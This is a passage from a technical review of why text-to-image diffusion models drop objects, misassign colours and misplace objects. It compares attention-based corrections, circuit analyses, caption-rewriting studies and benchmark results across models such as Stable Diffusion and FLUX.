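*Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) examined attention in the early steps of FLUX. When an object was missing or had the wrong attributes, the attention maps for the words involved tended to be diffuse and fragmented, while words for objects that came out well had compact maps. In one example, FLUX left out the building blocks in a playroom, and the map for "building blocks" was already scattered across the picture at step 5.

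The researchers then trained a small network to predict the finished picture's quality score from these early maps. Its predictions correlated with the actual scores at above 0.7, and the method worked on Stable Diffusion XL, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. The predictions are useful for abandoning bad pictures early, but the scores measure overall quality, including looks, rather than binding specifically.

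The correlation also doesn't show that diffuse attention causes the errors, because Cui and colleagues read the maps without changing them. An unusual object might be hard to draw and also produce a scattered map. The missing object could even cause the scattered map, since no region matches the words "building blocks" well if the picture contains nothing like them. In an example from Chefer and colleagues, a picture should contain a cat and a frog, but the frog is missing and the map for "frog" highlights irrelevant regions. To find out whether attention matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the picture changes.

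### Attend-and-Excite: every object needs a region

Attend-and-Excite, the method of Chefer and colleagues, targets omissions. It takes the average attention map $A^s$ of each object word $s$ at a resolution of 16×16 regions, ignores the start marker, and computes

$$L = \max_s\,\bigl(1 - \max_r A^s_r\bigr),$$

where $r$ runs over the regions. The inner maximum finds the region where a word is strongest, and the outer one picks the most neglected word. In the omission case in the table, "cube" peaks at 0.30 and "sphere" at 0.25, so the loss is 0.75 and comes from "sphere". The method then shifts the noisy latent $z_t$ in the direction that lowers the loss,

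$$z_t' = z_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{z_t} L,$$

and continues denoising from there. It does this in the first 25 of 50 steps and leaves the network's parameters unchanged.

At three of these steps, the method repeats the update until every object word reaches a minimum weight somewhere. This minimum rises from 0.05 to 0.5 to 0.8 over the three steps. Two words can't both have a weight of 0.8 in the same region, so the last threshold also forces the objects apart. The method smooths each map before taking the maximum, because otherwise a single patch with a high weight could satisfy the loss when only part of an object appears, such as an animal's silhouette.

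In one study, 65 participants chose Attend-and-Excite over three alternatives, including plain Stable Diffusion, in 91% of their answers for prompts with two animals. The method's loss doesn't include colour words, but colour binding also improved somewhat. Chefer and colleagues suggest that strengthening a noun also strengthens the colour that the text encoder has mixed into the noun's vector.

### SynGen: a colour should share its noun's map

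Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, address binding directly. Their method, SynGen, uses a parser to find which modifiers belong to which noun. It rescales each word's map to add up to 1 across the picture and measures the distance between two maps $p$ and $q$ as

$$D(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_r (p_r - q_r)\log\frac{p_r}{q_r}.$$

The loss adds the distances between each noun's map and its modifiers' maps, then subtracts the average distances between those maps and the maps for the rest of the prompt. Lowering the loss pulls related maps together and pushes unrelated ones apart. SynGen updates the latent in the same way as Attend-and-Excite, also for the first 25 steps.

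In the leakage case in the table, "red" is slightly closer to the wrong noun, at a distance of 0.36 from "sphere" and 0.40 from "cube". After correction, its distance from "sphere" rises to 2.28 and its distance from "cube" falls to 0.02.

Both parts of the loss matter. Raters compared pictures for 100 prompts and preferred the full method for 27, the version that only pushes maps apart for 3, and the version that only pulls them together for none. For most of the other prompts, no version won a majority. More objects went missing without the pushing term, and objects blurred into each other without the pulling term.

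Rassin and colleagues also had people count errors on prompts from the Attend-and-Excite paper:

| Method | Attributes on a wrong object | Objects missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 68.6% | 20.6% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 63.8% | 1.4% |
| SynGen | 23.8% | 2.8% |

Attend-and-Excite nearly eliminated missing objects by giving every noun a strong attention region, but it left most binding errors. SynGen, which aligns each colour's attention with that of its noun, reduced both kinds of error. These results fit the attention explanation well.

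This isn't complete proof, however, because both methods calculate their loss from attention but then change the latent, which feeds into every layer of the denoiser. The improvement could come partly from other effects of that change.

### Composable Diffusion: one prediction per phrase

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, avoid mixing the words in the first place. They split the prompt into phrases $c_1,\dots,c_n$, have the denoiser predict the noise for each phrase separately, and combine the predictions:

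$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_i)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr).$$

With one phrase, the formula is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The formula comes from treating each phrase as a separate condition on the picture, so their probabilities multiply and their noise predictions add.

The researchers first tried this on the small public version of GLIDE, splitting one prompt into "a pink sky in the horizon", "a sailboat at the sea" and "overwater bungalows". Combining the predictions for the three phrases produced the bungalows, which GLIDE had left out when given the whole description as one sentence.

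They also trained models on rendered shapes, including one on pictures labelled with the position of a single object. Given three positions, this model placed objects correctly at all three in 77.4% of pictures, compared with 23.3% for the best earlier method. Relations such as "to the left of" were much harder to combine. Accuracy fell from 83.7% for one relation to 8.0% for three, whereas it would have been about 59% for three if each relation had succeeded independently 83.7% of the time.

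Splitting the prompt keeps "red" out of the prediction for "a blue sphere", but it doesn't assign each phrase to a region. Suppose the prediction for the red value of one pixel is 0.2 without a prompt, 0.1 for "a red cube" and 0.3 for "a blue sphere". The two differences from the unprompted prediction cancel, so the pixel gets no guidance. This competition may explain why the method often fuses objects. Liu and colleagues report hybrids of a bird and a flower, usually when both objects belong in the centre of the picture. The method also can't repair an error within a phrase. For example, "a bear in a red forest" gave a red bear.

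### The corrections compared

Sueyoshi and Matsubara (2023), in *Predicated Diffusion*, tested these methods on the same 400 prompts, each with two objects and an adjective for each. All used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their own method turns the prompt into logical statements, such as "the dog is black" and "the black object is a dog", and then into losses on the attention maps. These are human ratings, in per cent of pictures:

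| Method | Object missing | Missing or fused | Attribute leakage | Faithful to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 64.8 | 73.5 | 88.5 | 6.0 |
| Composable Diffusion | 49.3 | 83.5 | 88.5 | 3.8 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 28.0 | 35.8 | 64.5 | 19.3 |
| SynGen | 23.3 | 29.3 | 40.3 | 36.8 |
| Predicated Diffusion | 10.0 | 16.5 | 33.0 | 44.8 |

Composable Diffusion left out fewer objects than plain Stable Diffusion but fused so many that its results were worse overall. The methods that act on attention did much better, and those with a term for adjectives reduced leakage most. But even the best method's images matched the prompt less than half the time, so these corrections don't remove every cause of failure in this model.

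### Finding a failure is not the same as repairing it

In *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix* (October 2026), Wu and Summa changed the attention weights themselves, one part of the denoiser at a time. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, whose U-Net denoisers shrink the image grid and then enlarge it. Each of their 216 prompt pairs described a common and a rare version of the same scene, such as a red pizza and a blue one.

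Signs of trouble were detectable in the text encoder's output before denoising began. The researchers measured how poorly the vectors for the attribute, object and context predicted the encoder's output for the whole prompt. This measure separated common from rare combinations perfectly, though simply counting how often each combination occurs already did fairly well. Among the rare prompts, those with poorer predictions tended to fail more often (rank correlation 0.68).

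In the deepest part of the denoiser's shrinking half, the colour word's attention stayed closer to its object for common prompts than for rare ones. No other part showed a larger difference in that direction, though the first block of Stable Diffusion XL's enlarging half showed a larger one in the opposite direction. Strengthening the colour word in the deepest part of the shrinking half had no detectable effect on the picture. Strengthening it in the enlarging half raised the share of the object's pixels with the right colour by only 0.6 percentage points in XL and 0.8 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and neither gain remained statistically significant after correction for the number of places tested. The difference between the effects at the two locations was clearer in XL (0.7 points, p = 0.003) than in 1.5 (0.6 points, p = 0.19).

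Cross-attention is necessary for colouring objects correctly. When Wu and Summa made all its weights equal in the first block of XL's upsampling half, the share of correctly coloured pixels fell by 13 percentage points. But strengthening the colour word's influence is evidently not enough to give an object an unusual colour.

Trying to repair the text vectors did no better. The researchers trained small add-ons to make the vectors of rare prompts resemble those of common ones. On six prompts, these add-ons lowered the share of correct pixels by 6.8 points, while an intervention in cross-attention raised it by 2.7. This is evidence only against that training goal, because the WiCLP correction, which was trained on the denoising loss, did improve colours.

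The results weaken a simple version of the attention explanation, in which an object has the wrong colour because its colour word gets too little weight. They are less informative about swaps and leakage, because each prompt had one object and one colour, with no second coloured object to cause confusion. SynGen also works differently, by moving a colour word's attention from one object to another and reshaping the latent over 25 steps.

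Wu and Summa predict that Attend-and-Excite and SynGen would work just as well, with less computation, if they used only the attention in the enlarging half of the network. They have not tested this.

### Does the explanation hold for diffusion transformers?

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 put text tokens and image regions into one sequence, where every item can attend to every other, instead of using separate cross-attention. The vector for "cube" therefore changes as the image forms, and it can come to reflect whether the image contains a cube.

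Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, found that a linear probe on the key vector of an object's word in FLUX.1-dev could predict whether the object would be missing from the image, with up to 91% accuracy in the middle layers. Early in denoising, this absence signal is present for every object, and it fades as an object appears.

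They then strengthened this signal. For each selected attention head, they computed the average difference between the keys of missing and present objects, scaled it to a direction $\theta$ of length 1, and changed the word's key $k$ during the early steps:

$$k' = k + \alpha\sigma\theta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the usual spread of keys along that direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Keys determine how strongly image regions attend to a word, so this is a direct intervention in attention. The results for FLUX.1-dev were:

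| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Six objects | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Colour | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| Texture | 0.642 | 0.704 |
| Shape | 0.500 | 0.582 |

The change restored many missing objects but barely improved colours. Similarly, in Attend-and-Excite, making a word more prominent helped with omissions much more than with binding. The colour score also started as the highest of the three attribute scores, which left less room for improvement.

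Evidence on colour comes from *DifFRACT* (June 2026), in which Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov replaced some components of FLUX.1-schnell with approximations made up of features that each respond to something recognisable, such as a cat's eyes. This let them trace which earlier features activate a later one, across both words and image regions, and test the trace by strengthening or suppressing features.

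These traces suggest possible pathways for attribute binding, and they helped the researchers override an object's usual colour. Adjusting the features in a trace worked more often than adjusting the final feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than adjusting features that merely tended to be active at the same time.

The method holds the attention weights fixed while it computes a trace, so it can show what information travels from "red" to a region but not why that region attends to "red". The traces also cover only 16 of the model's 57 blocks.

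Neither experiment changes how much the attention maps of two colour words overlap. CCG Diffusion comes closest to testing this in a diffusion transformer, by steering each word towards its own region in Sana. In most comparisons, steering had less effect in Sana than in Stable Diffusion, so attention maps may explain a smaller share of the errors in newer models.

### What the corrections cost

Calculating the loss and its gradient slows generation. Rassin and colleagues measured an average of 4 seconds per picture for Stable Diffusion, 8.8 for Attend-and-Excite and 9.8 for SynGen. Composable Diffusion needs one prediction per phrase at every step, plus one without a prompt, so the amount of computation grows with the number of phrases.

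Pushing the latent too far also damages the picture, because the denoiser then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. When SynGen intervened in all 50 steps instead of 25, more pictures were blurred. Sueyoshi and Matsubara noticed that SynGen often drew several copies of small objects such as birds and balloons.

Forcing objects apart can make pictures less faithful when the objects belong together. For prompts such as "a man holding a bag", Attend-and-Excite cut the rate of missing objects from 31.5% to 7.5%, but the share of faithful pictures also fell, from 33.5% to 27.5%. Objects that animals should have held were often on the ground or floating in the air, while pictures of people tended to look worse overall. SynGen shrank the green shirt on a teddy bear, apparently because its loss pushes the attention maps for "shirt" and "bear" apart.

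SynGen also depends on its parser. If the parser misses the link between "red" and "cube", the method has nothing to align and behaves like ordinary Stable Diffusion. Repeated nouns can also cause errors. Sueyoshi and Matsubara warn that their loss is unsuitable for "a black dog and a white dog", which has the same form as the prompt about a red cube and a blue cube. SynGen seems to handle such prompts better, since raters saw no substantial decline on prompts such as "a sliced tomato and a skewered tomato".

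## How does a network decide where to put one object relative to another?

To place two objects correctly, a network has to use the order of the words in the prompt, because "a square above a circle" and "a circle above a square" contain the same words but describe different pictures. A colour word such as "red" usually stands right next to the noun it describes, which helps show where it belongs, but "above" stands between two nouns and gives each a different place. The network also can't rely only on which noun comes first, because "a circle below a square" starts with the circle but describes the same picture as "a square above a circle".

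*Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. The text vectors must show which noun is the subject of the relation and which is its object. The denoiser must be able to tell one part of the picture from another, and must learn which grammatical role goes with which place.

Attention takes a weighted average of token vectors, which is the same in any order, so the vectors themselves have to contain the order. Likewise, the vectors for image regions have to contain the regions' positions. Chang and colleagues found that most open-source diffusion code adds no position code to the image regions, and their early experiments failed until they added one. Convolutions can partly make up for a missing position code, because the padding at the picture's edge reveals where the edge is, but that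 information takes many layers to reach the middle.

Putting each object in the right position seems to be harder than drawing the right objects. Small models were trained on photographs of two household objects side by side, then tested on new pairs. Their most common error was reversing the relation, which happened in 41.9% of the pictures the researchers sorted. Only 13.8% were correct.

### Learning to place two shapes

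*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* gives the most detailed account of how a network places one object relative to another. Wang and colleagues trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 pictures, each with a red shape and a blue shape. The captions, such as "red triangle is above blue circle", cover eight directions, with several phrasings for each, and leave out each colour word half the time.

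Some of the models received text vectors from T5, and others received random vectors. Each token's random vector is a fixed list of random numbers plus a code for the token's position in the prompt. These vectors contain no grammar or meaning, so the denoiser has to work out both from the words' identity and order.

One version had random vectors without the position code. For this model, "red square above blue circle" is an unordered set of words that fits four pictures equally well:

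- a red square above a blue circle
- a blue circle above a red square
- a red circle above a blue square
- a blue square above a red circle.

Two of the four combinations have the right colours, and only one of those also has the right arrangement. The model drew both shapes in 86% of its pictures, so choosing at random among the four would give scores of about 0.43 for binding and 0.21 for relations. The model scored 0.415 and 0.207.

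The models that did receive word order learned colours first, then shapes, then binding, and relations last. This order is partly a result of the scoring, because a picture can pass the relation check only if its colours and shapes are paired correctly. The models learned faster with T5, and the stages came closer together.

### From a relation word to a place on the canvas

The largest model with random vectors has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that compute separate sets of weights. Wang and colleagues traced the placement of the first-named shape mainly to two heads. For "square above circle", they work as follows:

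1. Head 8 in layer 2 compares the position code of each image region with the word "above". The scores are highest at the top of the canvas and fall smoothly towards the bottom.
2. The same head writes a tag into the high-scoring regions, which marks them as the place for the first-named shape.
3. Head 3 in layer 4 makes the tagged regions attend to the word "square", and the square forms there.

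The score in the first step is $(W_Q\,p)\cdot(W_K\,v)$, where $p$ is the region's position code, $v$ is the vector of the relation word, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that the head has learned. The researchers compared the resulting maps with an ideal slope,

$$T(x,y) = d_x\,x + d_y\,y,$$

where $x$ runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, $y$ runs from −1 at the top to 1 at the bottom, and $(d_x, d_y)$ is the direction. "Above" has the direction (0, −1), so the slope is 1 along the top edge, 0 in the middle and −1 along the bottom. For "above and to the left", the direction is (−1, −1)/√2, and the slope runs from 1.41 in the top left corner to −1.41 in the bottom right. The head's real maps combine in a similar way, and its map for "below and right" is the sum of those for "below" and "right".

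The relation head is active from the first denoising step, when the image is still pure noise, because it depends only on the regions' positions. The shape head becomes active around steps 4 to 8 of 14. For the second-named shape, a small group of heads, rather than a single head, reads the relation word.

The researchers also tested whether these heads matter by cutting connections. When they stopped the relation words from acting through the layer-2 head, relation accuracy fell from 67% to 33%. That is close to chance, because their check accepts "above and to the right" for "above", so two shapes placed at random would pass roughly 30% of the time. When they stopped the shape words from acting through the layer-4 head, shape accuracy fell only from 90% to 76%, which suggests that other parts of the network can partly do the same job. Cutting other heads made almost no difference.

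They also tested the link between the two heads by adding the layer-2 head's output to the position codes. This was enough to make the tagged regions attend to "square" in the layer-4 head. Without the added output, attention showed no clear pattern.

### With T5, the last noun carries the relation

The models with T5 vectors place shapes about as accurately, but they get the relation from a different word. Wang and colleagues hid one word at a time from the denoiser. For a prompt like "red square above blue circle", hiding "above" had little effect. Hiding "circle" lowered shape, binding and relation accuracy by 50%, and hiding "square" lowered relation accuracy by 15%.

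T5 lets every token draw on the whole sentence, so its vector for "circle" already includes something of "above". To measure how much, the researchers modelled that vector as a sum of parts:

$$V^{*}_{\text{circle}} \approx V_{\text{circle}} + V_{\text{blue}} + V_{\text{square}} + V_{\text{above}}.$$

Across all prompts, the relation accounted for about 12% of the variation in the last noun's vector, and the noun itself accounted for 37.5%. The denoiser passes text vectors through a small network, which raised the relation's share to 21% and lowered the noun's to 15%. A head in layer 3 then turns the relation part of the vector into the same kind of slope across the canvas that the random-vector model uses.

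Arithmetic on this single vector can move the shapes. In one test, the researchers subtracted the part for "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right". The shapes moved into the new arrangement and kept their colours and forms.

### One extra word

The training captions never put "the" directly before a shape or its colour. Wang and colleagues tested what happens if the prompt has "the" before the second object, as in "red square is above the blue circle":

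| Text vectors | Binding, usual wording | Binding, with "the" | Relation, usual wording | Relation, with "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with word order | 0.855 | 0.877 | 0.843 | 0.862 |
| Random, without word order | 0.415 | 0.416 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| T5 | 0.820 | 0.894 | 0.808 | 0.498 |
| CLIP | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.759 | 0.782 |

When "the" was added to the prompt, the model with T5 still drew the right shapes in the right colours but often put them in the wrong places. Adding "the" changes the vector for "circle", and part of that change lies along the directions that encode the relations, so it affects where the denoiser places the shapes. The errors were systematically biased, because the offsets between the two shapes should average to zero over all eight relations but instead averaged 34 pixels horizontally and 25 vertically in a picture 128 pixels wide. Colour synonyms and inverted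 sentences also caused large drops in relation accuracy.

The researchers attribute this fragility to reading the object and the relation from one vector, but their results with CLIP's text encoder complicate that explanation. The smaller of their two CLIP models also depends mostly on the last noun, yet adding "the" didn't hurt it (0.814 before, 0.819 after). The cause must therefore include how T5 in particular changes a noun's vector when the wording changes.

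Rewording also hurts the random-vector model. Adding "the" before both objects lowered its score on a stricter relation check from 0.758 to 0.614. But all these models were trained on a few rigid caption templates, and a model trained on millions of varied captions would probably learn that "the" is irrelevant to position.

### Do full-size models work this way?

Wang and colleagues applied their tools to PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model with a similar architecture. The model achieved more than trivial accuracy on only 8 of 30 object pairs, and some objects tended to appear on one side regardless of the prompt. For the prompt it handled best, "A dog is on the left of a human", hiding the relation word reduced accuracy the most, although the nouns mattered too. This result resembles the random-vector circuit more than the T5 one, but it comes from a single prompt.

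FLUX.1-schnell also has features in its text pathway that become active on the words "left" and "right", whatever the object. Mazur and colleagues, who found these features, used prompts such as "a red house on the left, a blue car on the right". Strengthening the "right" feature and suppressing the "left" one put the red object in the right half of the picture in 85% of 80 generations, against 39% when they only suppressed "left". The opposite change preserved the composition in 97.5% of cases, as expected, because the red object was already on the left.

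They found no clear features for position on the image side. Their prompts also give each object its own position word, which makes the task more like attribute binding than a prompt such as "a house to the left of a car" would.

The stripped text vectors of Spingarn and colleagues offer another test for the T5 circuit. They remove the information it depends on, because the last noun's vector no longer contains anything about the rest of the prompt. FLUX.2 Klein's position score fell only slightly with these vectors, even though the model left out objects much more often, so the loss of context seems to have done little harm to placement itself. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also placed objects about as well as before, but they did so poorly with normal vectors too, so their scores had little room to fall.

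Word order mattered. Spingarn and colleagues could accurately infer a token's position in the prompt from its vector, and complex prompts worked best when the stripped vectors kept that information.

T5 may also mix the contents of nouns less in ordinary prompts than in the captions about shapes. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) encoded whole prompts, kept only the vectors of one word or phrase, replaced the rest with padding and had FLUX-schnell draw the result. In 89% of 15,950 pairs of items, the picture drawn from one item's vectors showed no sign of the other item. One exception was "pool" from "a pool by a table", which produced a pool table. But this method detects only things that can appear in a picture, and "left of" has no appearance of its own, so the nouns' vectors could still contain relations.

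Wang and colleagues suggest that the text encoder could be the bottleneck for spatial relations in real models. The experiments with stripped vectors suggest otherwise for diffusion transformers, whose denoisers can apparently infer a relation from the words and their order. That evidence is stronger because it comes from full-size models, and the random-vector circuit shows how a denoiser could make that inference.

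### Do text encoders preserve relations?

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *CoMPaSS*, blame the encoders more directly. They took 6,320 descriptions of the form "A to the left of B" and compared each with three variants:

- "B to the right of A", which means the same
- "A to the right of B", which reverses the relation
- "B to the left of A", which swaps the objects.

An encoder passes a case if the variant with the same meaning as the original gets the most similar embedding. Guessing would pass a third of the time. Three CLIP encoders passed 0, 1 and 2 of the 6,320 cases, and T5-XXL passed 306, or 4.8%. The most similar embedding usually belonged to "A to the right of B", which differs from the original by one word.

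This shows that overall similarity follows the wording, but a smaller part of the embedding could still encode the relation. Chang and colleagues trained classifiers to recover a noun's role from text vectors. The classifiers trained on T5 vectors worked almost perfectly on new examples, while those trained on CLIP vectors only memorised the training data.

A denoiser can place objects correctly even with CLIP's vectors. Wang and colleagues used the CLIP encoder that passed 2 of the 6,320 comparisons, yet their larger model with this encoder got the relation right in about 98% of the pictures that had the right coloured shapes (0.759 / 0.772). There were only three shapes and two colours, so the model may have learned each combination separately, which would be impossible for ordinary prompts.

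Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, TENOR, which adds each token's position code again at every step where the image attends to the text. TENOR has no trainable parameters, but the denoiser needs brief further training to use it. When models were trained on the same pictures with clear spatial captions, adding TENOR raised the GenEval position score from 0.39 to 0.54 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.56 to 0.60 for FLUX.1. The older model, which has a CLIP encoder and a U-Net, evidently had more trouble using word order.

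### A horse riding an astronaut

A model may also draw the usual arrangement when the prompt asks for the opposite. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) reports that Google's Parti was "very resistant" to putting a horse on top of an astronaut. It sometimes succeeded if the prompt avoided the word "riding" and asked for a horse sitting on an astronaut's shoulders, but most of those pictures had errors too. Parti builds pictures piece by piece and is not a diffusion model, so denoising can't be the only cause of the problem.

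In *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, Lovering and Pavlick (2023) tested whether the training data explains such failures in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They counted combinations of subject, verb and object in the model's training captions and generated a picture for each of about 769 combinations. Five people then rated how well each picture matched its combination. For combinations whose reverse never occurred in the captions, each tenfold increase in frequency raised the rating by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

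For combinations that never occurred, the frequency of the reverse combination had no significant effect (−0.06, p = 0.38). The usual role of each noun mattered more. "A ball chasing a dog" seems to fail because balls are usually chased, regardless of what chases them. But the model drew nearly all unseen combinations badly, so a common reverse could hardly have made them worse.

Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue instead that models fail at "mouse chasing cat" because the many pictures of cats chasing mice interfere. Models can draw "mouse chasing boy", which should also be rare in the training data. The mouse is the chaser in both prompts, so its usual role can't explain the difference.

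Their benchmark covers ten actions, each in its usual and its reversed direction. A vision-language model scores how well each picture matches its own prompt and the opposite one. The bias is the opposite prompt's score minus the right prompt's score, in points out of 100, so a positive number means that the picture fits the opposite prompt better:

| Model | Bias, usual direction | Bias, reversed direction |
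|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | −26.3 | 23.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | −29.3 | 17.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −33.6 | 20.9 |
| AuraFlow 2 | −23.6 | 10.1 |
| DALL-E 3 | −27.7 | 16.0 |

All five models, from 2023 and 2024, tended to draw the usual direction regardless of which direction the prompt described. The size of the bias is less certain, because the scoring model may have the same bias and label an ambiguous picture as a cat chasing a mouse. Newer models generally place objects better but still make errors.

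A controlled experiment by Chang and colleagues supports the idea that a noun's usual place in the training images affects where the network puts the object. They trained diffusion models to stack two icons, with captions such as "a cup is on top of a hat". If some icons appeared only at the top or only at the bottom during training, accuracy on new pairs never reached 100%, and with smaller sets of icons it levelled off below 50%. When every icon appeared equally often in both places, the models learned to stack new pairs perfectly.

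Correct information in the text pathway may also fail to change the picture. When Mazur and colleagues gave FLUX.1-schnell the prompt "a bicycle with square wheels", its text feature for roundness correctly became much weaker, but the wheels stayed round. They suggest that the text loses influence in later denoising steps and can't override what the image side has learned about wheels. They did not trace a reversed action, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens with a prompt like "a horse riding an astronaut".

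## How much do training data, model size and reward training help?

Better captions and reward training can reduce binding and placement errors without changing a model's design. Reward training has produced the largest measured gains, in one case raising a GenEval position score from 0.24 to 0.99. Part of that gain may come from the model learning what the scoring software accepts, but some of it carries over to other tests. Larger models also tend to make fewer errors, but developers usually improve the data and the text encoder at the same time, so size may not be the only cause.

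### What web captions leave out

Most image generators learned from pictures and captions collected from the web. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper by Betker, Goh and colleagues on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, says these captions simply describe the main subject. They often omit background objects, such as the sink in a kitchen, and the number, positions, colours and sizes of objects. Many are wrong. For example, the text attached to one picture of a bathtub was an advertisement for a plumbing shop.

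A model can fit image-caption data without learning to attach attributes to the right objects or place objects correctly. If a photograph of a red cup beside a blue bowl is captioned "my new kitchen", the caption doesn't help the denoiser predict which object is red. Even a full caption may add little, because at most training steps the noisy image already shows roughly where the cup and the bowl are. If the caption includes the words "left of", they can lower the loss only at the noisiest steps.

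Chatterjee, Stan and colleagues (2024), in *Getting it Right*, counted 11 spatial words in several caption collections. These are the shares of captions containing each word, in per cent. The last column is for new captions that the researchers generated for the LAION images:

| Word | LAION (web captions) | COCO (written by annotators) | LAION images, new captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.27 | 0.16 | 24.36 |
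| right | 0.75 | 0.47 | 21.7 |
| above | 0.16 | 0.61 | 14.27 |
| below | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4.07 |
| Sum for all 11 words | 6.03 | 21.05 | 284.7 |

The true share of captions that relate two objects is probably lower still, since "right" also occurs in phrases such as "right now". But if 0.16% is typical, a web collection of a billion captions contains 1.6 million uses of "above", so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. Another reason is that a model loses little by ignoring spatial words.

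### Captions with more spatial detail

Chatterjee and colleagues created the new captions, a dataset called SPRIGHT, by having the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 write two sentences about the spatial relations in each of about six million images. Human annotators checked a sample of these sentences and judged about a third of them incorrect.

The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on 13,500 of the images, using the ordinary caption half the time and the spatial one otherwise. In a second experiment they used only 444 images, each with more than 18 objects. VISOR, in the table, is a benchmark of prompts that relate two objects:

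| Measure | Before | 13,500 images | 444 crowded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench, spatial relations | 0.151 | 0.184 | 0.213 |
| VISOR, both objects present | 47.8% | 53.6% | 60.7% |
| VISOR, right arrangement if both are present | 63.2% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

The number of objects in the training images seems to matter, in addition to spatial captions. After training on 444 images with fewer than six objects each, the T2I-CompBench score fell to 0.131, which was lower than before training.

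The results on GenEval were less encouraging. Training on the crowded images raised the position score only from 0.07 to 0.11. The resulting model drew both objects in 59% of the two-object images, so random placement would have scored about 0.15. The colour attribution score fell from 0.17 to 0.15, which could be chance.

Using too many spatial captions also lowered the T2I-CompBench score, from 0.178 when half the captions were spatial to 0.140 when all of them were, because the model then left out objects. This comparison included no share below 25%, so it doesn't separate the effect of the spatial captions from that of the new images.

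### DALL-E 3 and its captioner

Betker and colleagues at OpenAI rewrote the captions of an entire training set. They built a captioner, a language model that receives a CLIP embedding of the image, and trained it further on long descriptions of subjects, backgrounds, colours and styles. To test the effect of the new captions, they trained three identical diffusion models with T5 text encoders on the same images, using the original captions for one, 95% short synthetic captions for another and 95% long synthetic captions for the third.

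Both models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly better on ordinary prompts and much better on long, descriptive ones. But the scores measured CLIP similarity, which barely changes when colours are swapped, so this otherwise well-controlled experiment provides little evidence about binding.

DALL-E 3, trained on 95% synthetic captions, did far better than DALL-E 2 on attributes. T2I-CompBench scores rose from 59.2% to 81.1% for colour, from 54.7% to 67.5% for shape and from 63.7% to 80.7% for texture. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists GenEval scores for the two models that rise from 0.10 to 0.43 for position and from 0.19 to 0.45 for colour attribution. Betker and colleagues warn against crediting the captions alone, because DALL-E 3 had many other improvements that they did not test separately.

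A model trained on long captions works best with long prompts, so OpenAI had GPT-4 expand short ones. The longer prompts raised the share of DrawBench images that a vision-language model judged correct from 70.4% to 81.0% for DALL-E 3, but only from 49.0% to 52.4% for DALL-E 2.

Object placement remained unreliable. Betker and colleagues attribute this to the captioner, which often got positions wrong. This explanation fits the data hypothesis, but they did not test it by training on captions with correct positions.

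How completely captions describe their images may matter more than the amount of training data. *Harnessing Caption Detailness for Data-Efficient Text-to-Image Generation*, a 2025 paper, rates captions by how much of the image they cover and how fully they describe each object. Training on the 20% of the data selected by this measure gave better results than training on all of it. The benchmarks test prompt following in general, not just binding.

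Newer models mostly learn from captions written by vision-language models. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue, without giving counts, that these captions list the objects but seldom specify complex relations among them. The icon-stacking experiment by Chang and colleagues is still the best direct evidence that data can cause placement errors.

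### Why combined skills arrive late

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studies how a diffusion model learns to combine properties. Each picture shows one circle or triangle, which is red or blue and large or small. Instead of a caption, the model receives three numbers that specify these properties, so a text encoder can't cause its errors.

The model was trained on four of the eight combinations and tested on the other four. At around the 20th pass through the data, it learned the combinations that differed from a training example in only one property. It learned to produce the small blue triangle, which differed from every training example in at least two properties, rather suddenly at around the 40th pass. Before then, it had already learned to produce the right shape and size, but not to change the colour reliably.

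Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple formula. If a model has a chance $p$ of learning each of $n$ basic skills at every time step, the chance that it has learned all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P = \bigl(1-(1-p)^t\bigr)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the chance of having learned a particular skill is 65% after 10 steps and 88% after 20. The chance of having learned all four is 18% after 10 steps and 60% after 20. The formula assumes that the model learns the skills independently and never forgets them.

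The same multiplication applies to a finished model. The prompt "a small red cube and a large blue sphere" gives two attributes to each of two objects. If both objects appear and the model gets each attribute right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right in only 41% of pictures (0.8⁴). At 95% per attribute, the figure is 81% (0.95⁴), so a gain of 15 points per attribute roughly doubles the share of correct pictures.

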